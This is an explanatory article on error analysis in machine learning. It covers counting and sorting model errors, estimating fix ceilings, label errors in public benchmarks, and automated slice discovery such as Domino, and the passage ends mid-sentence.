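# Error analysis in machine learning: finding out why models fail and using the findings to improve them

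## How the error analysis loop works

Error analysis in machine learning is the study of a model's individual mistakes to decide what to change next. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a photo or a question, into an output, such as a label or a sentence, using patterns learned from data rather than hand-written rules. Engineers can try to improve a model by collecting more data, enlarging the model, training it for longer or rewording its instructions. Any of these can take weeks, and reading the mistakes first is a quick way to choose among them.

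An error is a case where the model's output differs from the answer stored as correct. Either the output or the stored answer may be wrong, since people write most stored answers and sometimes make mistakes, such as mislabeling a photo.

### Training and measuring a model

Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which contain millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, compares its outputs with the stored answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to those answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller, more specialized set of examples.

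*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes the usual division of the data into three sets. The learning algorithm runs on the training set. The team uses the development set to choose settings, decide which version to keep, and select errors to read. It uses the test set only to measure performance and may not base any decision on it. The test set is kept separate because a team that tries dozens of ideas and keeps whatever scores best on the development set slowly fits its choices to the quirks of that set, and its score there rises above what it would get on fresh data.

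Accuracy is the share of examples on which a model's output matches the stored answer. It applies only to data similar to the data it was measured on. In Ng's example, a team trains a cat detector on pictures from websites, and it does well when tested on more website pictures. The detector then does badly in a phone app because users upload blurrier, darker pictures.

### The parts of a vision-language model

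Many of the best-studied failures come from vision-language models, which give text answers about images. These models rely on embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent pieces of text or images. Training tends to give similar items similar vectors. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into an embedding, and predicts the next token from those before it.

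A vision-language model adds a vision encoder and a connector to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. The connector, usually a small network, then converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for its own tokens, as *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) describes. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, the patch vectors then enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits a model called LLaVA with making this three-part design standard.

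In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the default vision encoder has about 400 million weights, while the largest language model has 235 billion. The connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained only the connector in the first stage of joint training, on about 67 billion tokens. They kept the vision encoder and language model frozen, meaning that their weights stayed fixed. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens.

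The division matters for error analysis because a wrong answer about a photo can start in any of the three parts. The encoder may lose a detail, the connector may distort it, or the language model may receive it intact but not use it. *From Pixels to Words* attributes many spatial mistakes to the encoder because common encoders learn by matching images to captions, which rewards capturing the gist of a picture and discards texture and fine geometry. The paper argues for models without a separate encoder, so this diagnosis supports its own proposal.

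Such encoder-free models exist, but at modest scales the evidence so far favours keeping the encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained both designs at eleven sizes. The encoder-free models needed more computation to reach the same quality on image tasks throughout the measured range. The gap narrowed with scale, and the fitted curves, extrapolated beyond that range, cross at around 10²² arithmetic operations, far fewer than recent flagship models use in training. For captioning and for reading text in images, the crossing requires much more computation. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) also found encoder-free models behind, even when the language model was enlarged by as many weights as the encoder would have added.

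### How a good average hides a weak slice

Suppose a vision-language model answers one question about each of 1,000 photos and gets 900 right. Its accuracy is 90%. Now split the photos by the time of day at which someone took them:

| Photos | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 860 | 95.6% |
| Night | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The night photos form a slice, a subset whose members share a describable property. They make up a tenth of the data but account for 60 of the 100 errors. A second model that scored 90% on both day and night photos would have the same overall accuracy, but it would be far better for checking security cameras after dark.

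The average also hides progress on small slices of the data. If engineers doubled the accuracy on night photos to 80%, the overall figure would rise by only four points, and the same doubling on a slice of ten photos would barely change it. Around 2012, the leading object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, often missed objects that were partly hidden behind something else. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai estimated in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* that fixing this problem completely would have raised the overall score by only a few percent.

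Results from small slices are less reliable. With 100 night photos, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. With ten photos, the margin would be about thirty points, and the apparent weakness might be due to chance.

### One turn of the loop

Error analysis proceeds as a loop: collect errors, group them, find the cause, change something, measure again.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
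|---|---|---|
| Collect errors | The model and a development set | A list of errors, each with its input, output and stored answer |
| Group them | The list of errors | Failure modes, with a count for each |
| Find the cause | One failure mode and its examples | A cause that some test supports |
| Change something | The cause | A changed model or system |
| Measure again | The old and new versions, and examples kept out of the repair | A decision to keep or drop the change, and a new list of errors |

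In the photo example, the team collects 100 errors. Some will be label errors, where the stored answer is wrong. The fix for those is to correct the data set, and a team that mistakes them for model failures will look for a cause that does not exist.

Grouping sorts the remaining cases into failure modes, which are recurring, describable kinds of error such as "overlooks people in dark clothing at night". The simplest method, Ng's, is to read about a hundred errors and count how many fall into each category. Software can also search automatically for slices of the data where the model performs poorly. Either way, each category's share of the errors needs to be compared with its share of the whole set. Finding that 60 of 100 errors involve night photos suggests a particular weakness at night because night photos make up only a tenth of the set, but it would not if they made up 60%.

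A failure mode describes errors without explaining them. Its cause is the property of the data, model or system that produces the errors and would reduce them if removed. The model may fail at night because its training set held few night photos, because the vision encoder loses detail in dark images, or because the instructions never tell it to report that a picture is too dark to read. All three explanations fit the same 60 errors but call for different repairs, so this is the step where it is easiest to mistake a plausible explanation for a finding.

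Engineers then make one of four kinds of change. They can change the data by adding, removing or relabelling examples. They can change the architecture, meaning the parts of the model and how they connect. They can keep the model as it is and change its instructions or the workflow of steps and tools around it. Or they can combine several models so that one compensates for another's mistakes.

Suppose the team adds new night photos to the training set and fine-tunes the model. The model now corrects 30 of the 60 night errors, a repair accuracy of 50%, but gets 12 daytime photos wrong that it previously got right. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%, though whether the change is worthwhile depends on what those 12 photos are. The 50% is meaningful only because the team kept the 60 failures out of training; otherwise, the model could have memorized the answers. Since the team chose its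 repair by studying the development set, it should measure the final result on the test set.

### Two practices with similar names

In mathematics, error analysis is the study of how far a computed result lies from the true one because of rounding, approximation or imprecise measurements. A forward analysis bounds that distance, while a backward analysis looks for a slightly altered problem that the computed result solves exactly. Error analysis in this sense concerns the size of numerical errors and does not involve sorting mistakes by what they are about.

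Error-driven learning, the principle behind model training, is easy to confuse with the error analysis loop. The gap between a prediction and the correct answer determines how the algorithm adjusts each weight. Psychologists use the same principle to model how animals learn associations. During training, these adjustments happen automatically, millions of times, without anyone having to describe what went wrong. In error analysis, people describe the failure and then decide what to do about it. They can also find failures that training cannot correct by itself. For example, a network can fit every example in its training set and still fail on night photos if the set contains none.

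### A short history

The confusion matrix, a basic tool of error analysis, comes from research on hearing. In the early 1950s engineers rated telephone and radio channels by the percentage of words that listeners heard correctly. Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, objected that such a score treats all mistakes as equivalent. They had five women take turns reading syllables such as "pa" and "ka" through noise while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. They put the results in a table of 256 cells, one for each pairing of the 16 spoken consonants with the 16 written ones, and called such tables confusion matrices.

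The mistakes followed a pattern. At one level of heavy noise, listeners who heard "pa" wrote "ka" 65 times and "pa" only 51 times. Noise destroyed the cues for where in the mouth a speaker forms a consonant, but did much less damage to the cues that separate "p" from "b" or "b" from "m". Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, and other early researchers adapted the table for machines, with the true class on one side and the predicted class on the other.

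A confusion matrix suits a model that picks one label from a list. Object detectors can fail in more ways. To diagnose these failures, Hoiem and colleagues (2012) sorted the most confident false detections of two leading detectors into four types: a badly placed box, confusion with a similar object, confusion with a dissimilar object, and confusion with the background. For animals, more than half of these false detections were confusions with similar objects, mostly other animals. Hoiem and colleagues then calculated how much removing each type would improve the detectors' scores. Removing every background confusion would have added only 0.02 to the animal score, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a team would have gained little by working on backgrounds. The study inspired Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues' 2013 review of what the field still got wrong, *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*.

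Ng did much to turn such studies into a routine for working engineers. In lectures at Stanford, he presented error analysis as a way of debugging, using the example of a spam filter stuck at 20% error. He warned that some of the advice was debatable and some of it was bad for novel research. In his 2018 book, he wrote that many engineers were reluctant to do error analysis because trying out an idea feels more exciting than asking whether it is worth the time.

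In March 2021 Ng began a public campaign for what became known as data-centric AI. The letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* summarized the case as "AI systems = Code + Data". Ng argued that researchers had for decades held the data fixed and improved the code, but that many practical projects, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, would gain more from holding the code fixed and improving the data. The survey *Data-centric AI* (2023) attributes the idea's popularity mainly to this campaign.

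*The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021) describes a steel plant that wanted to detect 39 kinds of defect in sheet metal. The system was 76% accurate against a target of 90%, and several teams had adjusted the model for months without any gain. An engineer from Ng's company, Landing AI, looked at the data instead and noticed that two people had been drawing boxes around specks of lubricant in different ways. Within about two weeks, accuracy passed 90%. Ng's company sells tools for this work, and his account doesn't fully explain the gain. Only about 30 of the roughly 10,000 images showed that defect, too few to raise overall accuracy by 14 points if every image counts equally. Other corrections must have helped, or the score gave rare defects extra weight.

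A later MIT lecture, *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, is less one-sided and recommends work on both the data and the model, in a fixed order. It advises training a first model, using it to find faults in the data, and only then trying other models, repeating the last two steps as needed. The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) extends the data-centric approach to language models by counting prompt engineering, the rewording of a model's instructions, as work on data, since the model itself stays fixed.

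The first steps of the loop are harder with language models and agents than with classifiers. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a language model may write a page with one false sentence in it, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an error and, if so, what kind. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. The full record of its messages, tool calls and results is called a trace. If an agent fails at step 40 because it misread a file at step 3, the final output shows only that something went wrong, so the analyst has to work back through the trace to find the misreading.

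## Reading, sorting and counting errors by hand

Ng shows why counting errors is useful with the example of a cat detector that sometimes mistakes dogs for cats. An engineer wants to spend a month adding outside software that handles dogs better. Before agreeing, the team counts the dogs in about 100 development examples that the detector got wrong. If there are five, even a perfect fix for dogs would remove only about 5% of the errors. At a minute per picture, the count takes less than two hours.

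### The table and the ceiling

Ng does the counting in a spreadsheet, with a row for each error, a column for each category and a column for comments. This lets the team weigh several ideas in one reading. His example includes "great cats", meaning lions, panthers and other big cats that the detector takes for pets:

| Image | Dog | Great cat | Blurry | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | | | Unusual pit bull color |
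| 3 | | ✓ | ✓ | Lion at the zoo on a rainy day |
| 4 | | ✓ | | Panther behind a tree |
| … | | | | |
| Share of 100 errors | 8% | 43% | 61% | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one picture can have several tags. The people sorting the pictures don't need a list of categories at the start. After a dozen pictures, they may notice that many have an Instagram filter, so they add a column and recheck the earlier rows. The most useful categories are the kinds of error that someone has an idea for fixing, though Ng advises against recording only those.

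A category's ceiling is the most accuracy that fixing it could gain:

ceiling = overall error rate × the category's share of the errors

If a model is wrong on 10% of examples and a category holds 12 of 100 sampled errors, fixing every error in that category would raise accuracy by 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, from 90% to 91.2%. This is the category's ceiling. A real fix will usually gain less, because it misses some cases and may break others. A team also can't add up the ceilings of overlapping categories, because some errors would be counted more than once. For example, a blurry picture of a lion on a rainy day counts towards both "great cat" and "blurry", and the detector may still misclassify the lion after the picture is sharpened.

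The ceiling is more useful for ruling projects out than for choosing among the rest. To choose, Ng also considers how much progress the team can expect in each category and how much work it would take. A category that has a ceiling of one point and takes a day to fix may deserve attention before one that has a ceiling of four points but needs a new model.

### How far to trust a count of 12

A different random sample of 100 errors might have contained 9 or 16 cases from the same category. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the count. For an observed share p among n errors, its ends are

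(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down for rare categories. If a category never appears among 100 errors, the simple formula gives a range of exactly zero, while Wilson's runs from 0 to about 4%.

For a category that makes up 12% of the sample, the interval narrows slowly as the sample grows:

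| Errors read | Errors in the category | 95% interval for its share | Ceiling at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 6% to 24% | 0.6 to 2.4 points |
| 100 | 12 | 7% to 20% | 0.7 to 2.0 points |
| 500 | 60 | 9% to 15% | 0.9 to 1.5 points |

Ng estimates that about 20 errors give a rough sense of the main categories, 50 a good one and 100 a very good one. The intervals support this for large differences. In his table, the interval for great cats runs from 34% to 53% and the one for dogs from 4% to 15%, so great cats are clearly the bigger problem. But if a sample has 12 errors in one category and 8 in another, a team can't tell which is more common, and it shouldn't choose between two month-long projects on that difference alone.

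### Keeping part of the development set unread

When a team reads its model's errors, its choices overfit to the quirks of the development set faster, because people remember the examples they have studied and think of fixes that suit those examples.

Ng splits a large development set into an Eyeball set, which people read, and a Blackbox set, which the team uses only for automatic scoring and for choosing settings. With 5,000 examples and an error rate of 20%, a random tenth gives an Eyeball set of 500 examples with about 100 errors, leaving 4,500 examples for the Blackbox set. If accuracy then rises much faster on the Eyeball set than on the Blackbox set, the team has fitted its fixes to the examples it read and needs new ones. Without the split, the team would not discover this until the final test.

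More accurate models require larger Eyeball sets. At an error rate of 5%, finding 100 errors takes about 2,000 examples. Ng thinks a team with too little data for both parts should read all of it and accept a greater risk of overfitting. He makes an exception for tasks that people do badly, such as predicting which ad a user will click, where reading errors helps less because the reader often cannot tell why the model's answer was wrong.

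### Free notes on language model traces

A language model's output can be wrong in many more ways than a cat detector's. Ng's letter *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1* gives the example of a system that copies invoices into a database. It may get the due date, the amount or the currency wrong, confuse the payer's address with the biller's, or call the wrong function. He recommends building a quick prototype and reading a handful of outputs before deciding what to measure. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* adapts the count to systems that work in several steps. The team reads traces and tallies the errors to find which step most often did clearly worse than a person would have.

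Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, have turned this kind of reading into a procedure. They borrowed it from qualitative research, where researchers build categories out of interviews and field notes instead of starting from a fixed list. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, a guide they revised in September 2026, describe four steps:

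1. Gather traces that represent how people use the product. A team without users yet can generate test questions.
2. Read each trace and write a free note about anything wrong with it. Qualitative researchers call this open coding.
3. Group similar notes into failure modes and count each one. This is axial coding, which Husain and Shankar consider the most important step.
4. Keep reading until new traces neither reveal a failure mode nor change an existing one, a point called theoretical saturation.

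In an assistant for estate agents, for example, a reader might write "wrong tone for investor" on one trace and "too casual for luxury buyer" on another. The reader can then group both notes into one failure mode, a mismatch between tone and client.

Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. This saves time but makes the ceiling on improvement from each fix less exact. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may also make an unrelated mistake at step 20, in which case the agent would still fail after the first was fixed.

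Readers should also record what went wrong before asking why. In an example from Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link. The reader should note the missing link even if the agent has no way to fetch it. Leaving causes for later helps readers get through more traces and write better notes. The guide also recommends marking outputs as pass or fail instead of rating them from 1 to 5, because readers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and tend to choose middle scores when unsure.

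Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied traces, and more if the reader is still learning from them. Saturation works well for common failures but does not rule out rare ones. If a failure mode affects 3% of traces, a random sample of 30 has a 40% chance of missing it, and a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance. If it affects 1% of traces, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

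### Why they read before writing a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an output, such as whether a reply follows the refund policy, and is meant to make everybody judge alike. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) calls it a common mistake to write the rubric before reading the outputs. Readers with a checklist concentrate on its items and overlook other problems. In an example from *AI Evals*, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires. The team might realize only after reading several conversations that this process frustrates customers, which a rubric built from the policy would not have revealed.

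The criteria also change as people read. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in a 2024 paper. *Ground Truth Is the Spec* quotes the paper's central finding, that people need criteria to grade outputs but grading outputs helps them define those criteria. Drift affects the counts too. If a reader decides at trace 60 that a curt reply is a failure, the first 59 traces have been graded by the old standard, and the measured share of curt replies will be too low until the reader rechecks them.

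Reviewers are advised to annotate at least 30 traces before seeing any suggestions from an AI agent, because early suggestions can bias their judgment. After that, the agent may search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each one. A language model may also propose a first grouping of the notes, but it should not do the initial reading, approve the final categories, or supply the correct answers for testing an automatic grader.

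Otherwise, according to *AI Evals*, a model might file users' complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, so that a recurring complaint about slow replies never gets its own count. It might also group "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long" as login issues, although one needs a stability fix and the other a speed fix.

Husain describes a tool built on this division of labor called Error Discovery, which is a set of instructions for a coding agent. While the person annotates, the agent updates the list of failure modes, checks earlier traces against each new pattern, and picks which traces to read next. ai-evals-course's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026) restricts the tool to interactive sessions, with a person present. The agent first builds a page for reviewing the data and groups the traces by similarity so that the initial sample is varied.

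Husain and Shankar base their advice on their project work and on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and they describe it as opinion about what works in most cases. Separate experiments have tested how well language models name and sort errors on their own. When an agent searches for traces that resemble known failures, those failures will be more common among the traces the person reads than in actual use. Such a sample is good for discovering and describing failure modes, but only a random sample gives shares that a team can put into the ceiling formula. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch because targeted searches miss failures nobody has described yet.

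### Why wrong labels pile up among the errors

Ng gives label errors their own column, "mislabeled", with comments such as "labeler missed cat in background". In his example, the detector is initially wrong on 10% of the development set, and 6 of 100 errors are due to mislabeling. Label errors therefore account for 0.6 percentage points of the measured error, too little to worry about. When the team later reduces the measured error to 2%, the same 0.6 points make up 30% of it, so correcting the labels becomes worthwhile.

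For a yes/no task, the share follows from two numbers. Let e be the chance that a stored answer is wrong and m the chance that the model's answer is truly wrong, and assume that the two kinds of mistake occur independently. The model and the stored answer then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong they agree, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. With e = 3% and m = 5%, 10,000 examples divide like this:

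| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer right | 9,215 agree | 485 disagree |
| Stored answer wrong | 285 disagree | 15 agree |

There are 770 disagreements, and label errors cause 285 of them, or 37%, although only 3% of the labels are wrong. In general, the share is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + m(1 − e))

If the model were worse, with m = 20%, label errors would cause 11% of the disagreements. With m = 1%, they would cause 75%. When the model and the labels are equally reliable, label errors cause half of the disagreements.

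The reader never sees the 15 examples where both the model and the label are wrong, because they count as correct. In the table, correcting only the labels behind disagreements would put the model's accuracy at 95.15% instead of the true 95%. That gap is harmless, but it grows when the mistakes are not independent, for instance because the model learned from labels with the same faults. Correcting only the labels that one model got "wrong" also distorts comparisons between that model and a rival. Ng accepts the bias in product work, where checking 20 errors is much easier than checking 980 apparent successes, but not in a research paper. He adds that a team that corrects the development set should correct the test set in the same way.

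### Audits of public benchmarks

Label errors are common even in the data sets that researchers use to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular sets of images, text and audio. They used classifiers' confidence to estimate how many labels in each set were wrong, then flagged that number of the least plausible ones. Five online workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where workers checked only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

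On average, 51% of the flagged labels failed this test. The resulting error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles, and averaged 3.3%. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the software did not flag. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the two image sets where the researchers tested this.

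Newer audits of harder benchmarks have found far more errors, and correcting them does change model rankings. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked POPE, a test of whether vision-language models report objects that aren't in the picture. POPE's questions, such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?", cover 500 photos, and its answers come from an older set of labels. Two people looked at every photo and agreed on an answer of yes, no or ambiguous. Where the stored answer was yes, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original labelers had recorded a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had been inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear. Where the stored answer was no, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

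Ovis2-8B, one of the best models in the comparison, answered no to 210 of the 1,500 questions whose stored answer was yes. An engineer reading those 210 would be looking for objects the model had missed. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, at most 50 of the 210 remained as misses, so at least three quarters of the apparent failures came from the labels.

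The correction also changed the models' ranking, because the old labels had too many yes answers, which favored models that often answer yes. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54% of the questions, fell from first place to tenth on the benchmark's main score. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which answered yes to 44%, rose from twelfth to second.

Programming benchmarks grade answers with tests instead of labels, and tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. For each task, a model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each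 task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

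The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even though three engineers had reviewed each task before admitting it in 2024. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with. Bad tests are concentrated among those tasks for the same reason that wrong labels are concentrated among disagreements.

Auditing only failures cannot reveal tests that are too easy to pass. After OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, an independent reviewer responded with *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that included both passes and failures. The tests were often too lenient. One task asks for a way to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an address, so a solution that ignores the request can pass. OpenAI later audited the benchmark too, estimated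 that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

Auditors can more easily judge how often such false passes occur when they check every example in a random sample. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, did this for BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. They corrected 48 of 100 random examples and ran 16 systems on the old and new versions. On average, 16 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Some of these changes may reflect clearer questions, since Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 of them. In other cases, a system had made the same mistake as the person who wrote the stored query, such as counting duplicates twice, and was marked right. The CHESS system's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first.

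### When readers disagree

All of these counts depend on who reads the errors and what rule decides which ones count. Two readers can tag similar numbers of errors but choose different pictures. Suppose they read the same 100 errors and tag those caused by blur. One tags 14 and the other 12, but only 8 of their pictures are the same. The category then holds 8 errors if both readers must agree and 18 if one is enough. At an overall error rate of 10%, the ceiling ranges from 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the rule. That range is nearly as wide as the one from sampling, and reading more errors does not shrink it.

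The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 pictures, mostly ones in which neither saw blur. Given how often each uses the tag, they would agree on about 77 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

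The audits show the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the same 286 suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A team deciding whether to write stricter tests would see a problem more than twice as large in the engineers' review as in the agents' review.

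An earlier group of experts had found errors in 161 of 498 BIRD examples, or 32%. Jin and Zhu kept those, searched further with the help of an AI agent, and raised the total to 263, or 53%. They counted ambiguous questions as errors, and found them in 78 of the 263 examples, sometimes alongside other errors.

Changing the rule for what counts as an error can halve the count on the same examples. Northcutt and colleagues report 2,916 label errors among the 50,000 ImageNet images they studied, or 5.8%. That total includes images on which the five workers reached no majority and images where a majority saw both the labeled object and another one. A majority chose a different label instead for only 1,428 images, or 2.9%. The larger number is a better measure of how many labels are doubtful, and the smaller one of how many can be corrected.

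*AI Evals* recommends that most companies avoid such disputes by giving one expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, the final word. This makes the counts consistent, so a rise or fall from month to month is more likely to reflect a real change in the errors. But the counts can still be wrong, and they don't show which cases a second expert would have judged differently.

When several people must share the reading, they should first label the same examples independently. They then work out which part of the definition caused each disagreement, write a rule that settles it, and relabel the affected examples. Cases that no rule settles can get their own tag, as the ambiguous photos did in RePOPE, so that the team can calculate the ceiling with and without them.

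## Finding subgroups where a model fails

Someone reading 100 errors will probably notice a pattern behind a third of them, but could easily miss a pattern that is rare among 10,000 errors. Slice discovery uses software for the first search. The software takes a trained model and labeled data that the model did not train on, and returns groups of examples that share a property a person can describe and on which the model makes many errors.

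Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, express the first condition as a gap. If D is the full set of examples and Φ the part with the property, then

gap(Φ) = accuracy on D − accuracy on Φ

and the model underperforms on Φ when the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 20 points. In the earlier example of 1,000 photos, the gap for night photos was 90 − 40 = 50 points.

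It is hard to find a high-error group whose members share a describable property, especially if the data does not record that property. High error alone is easy to achieve. As Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), a program could put every wrong answer into one group, which would have an error rate of 100% but from which nobody would learn anything new.

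### Tables and images

In a table, each property has its own column, so a program can check every value and then every combination of values. Nine yes/no columns give 18 single conditions and 144 pairs, or 162 slices. Forty such columns give 3,200 slices. *AutoSlicer* (2022) shortens the search by skipping slices that are too small and any subset of a slice it has already flagged. Each slice the search returns comes with a description, such as "age over 60 and self-employed".

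Image datasets often don't record the attributes that define a subgroup, such as whether a photo was taken at night. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have learned to look for chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have had treatment yet. If the hospital's data does not record the drains, a query cannot find these patients.

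### How Domino works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method for such data that has three steps.

Domino embeds each image as a vector using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its matching text similar vectors. For X-rays and brain recordings, the researchers trained similar models on doctors' reports.

**Cluster.** Domino has to group images that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way. Adding the size of the error to the embedding as one more number often fails, probably because the other numbers drown it out. Domino instead fits a mixture model, which treats each example as coming from one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, mix of stored labels and mix of predictions. The fitting procedure adjusts the clusters to maximize

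ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its stored label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction, and P(Sⱼ) the share of the data in cluster j. The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count in the clustering. At γ = 0 they have no effect, and the examples are clustered by appearance alone. A large γ groups examples with the same kind of mistake even if the images have little in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise lowering it when the clusters look incoherent and raising it when they contain too few errors. Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those whose labels and predictions differ most.

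To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, so that the description of some misclassified bird photos isn't just "bird". It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase. For everyday photos, the phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on Wikipedia.

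### A test with planted slices

To score such a method, researchers need to know which slices it should find. Eyuboglu and colleagues built data sets with known weak slices, trained a model on each, and kept the 1,235 cases in which accuracy was clearly lower inside the slice than outside. Of these, 984 used photos, 221 chest X-rays and 30 brain recordings. The slices were of three kinds:

| Kind of slice | How the researchers planted it | Example from practice |
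|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class | Speech recognizers that heard few African American speakers in training |
| Spurious correlation | The label tends to occur with an irrelevant property | Skin cancer detectors that rely on the ink marks doctors make beside suspicious moles |
| Noisy labels | 1% to 30% of a subclass has wrong labels | Automatic labeling rules that work for only one type of scanner |

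Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photo settings, its top-ranked phrase named the slice or a synonym in 35% of cases with rare slices, 41% with correlation slices and 39% with noisy-label slices. The 36% may understate its ability, because a trained model can also have weak slices that nobody planted, and finding those did not count.

For spurious correlations, the much simpler method of splitting examples by the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino's clustering. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses will be in patients without a drain, so the list of misses is already close to the slice.

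### Do people draw the right conclusions?

With a real model, nobody knows the weak slices in advance, so a person has to look at each group of images and work out what it shows. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this. They trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photos and chose five of its classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class, they produced four slices with Domino, four with a method called PlaneSpot, and four by sampling the model's errors at random.

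PlaneSpot also clusters embeddings, but takes them from the last hidden layer of the model under test and adds the model's confidence to them. It favors clusters with both a high error rate and many errors.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 photos, without knowing which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they described one group on which they thought the model did badly and marked the photos that fitted the description, giving 180 hypotheses in total. To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to look for matching test photos, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They found enough photos to check 136 hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on a comparable sample of the class.

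By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The absolute figures also depend on how the researchers chose the photos for the check:

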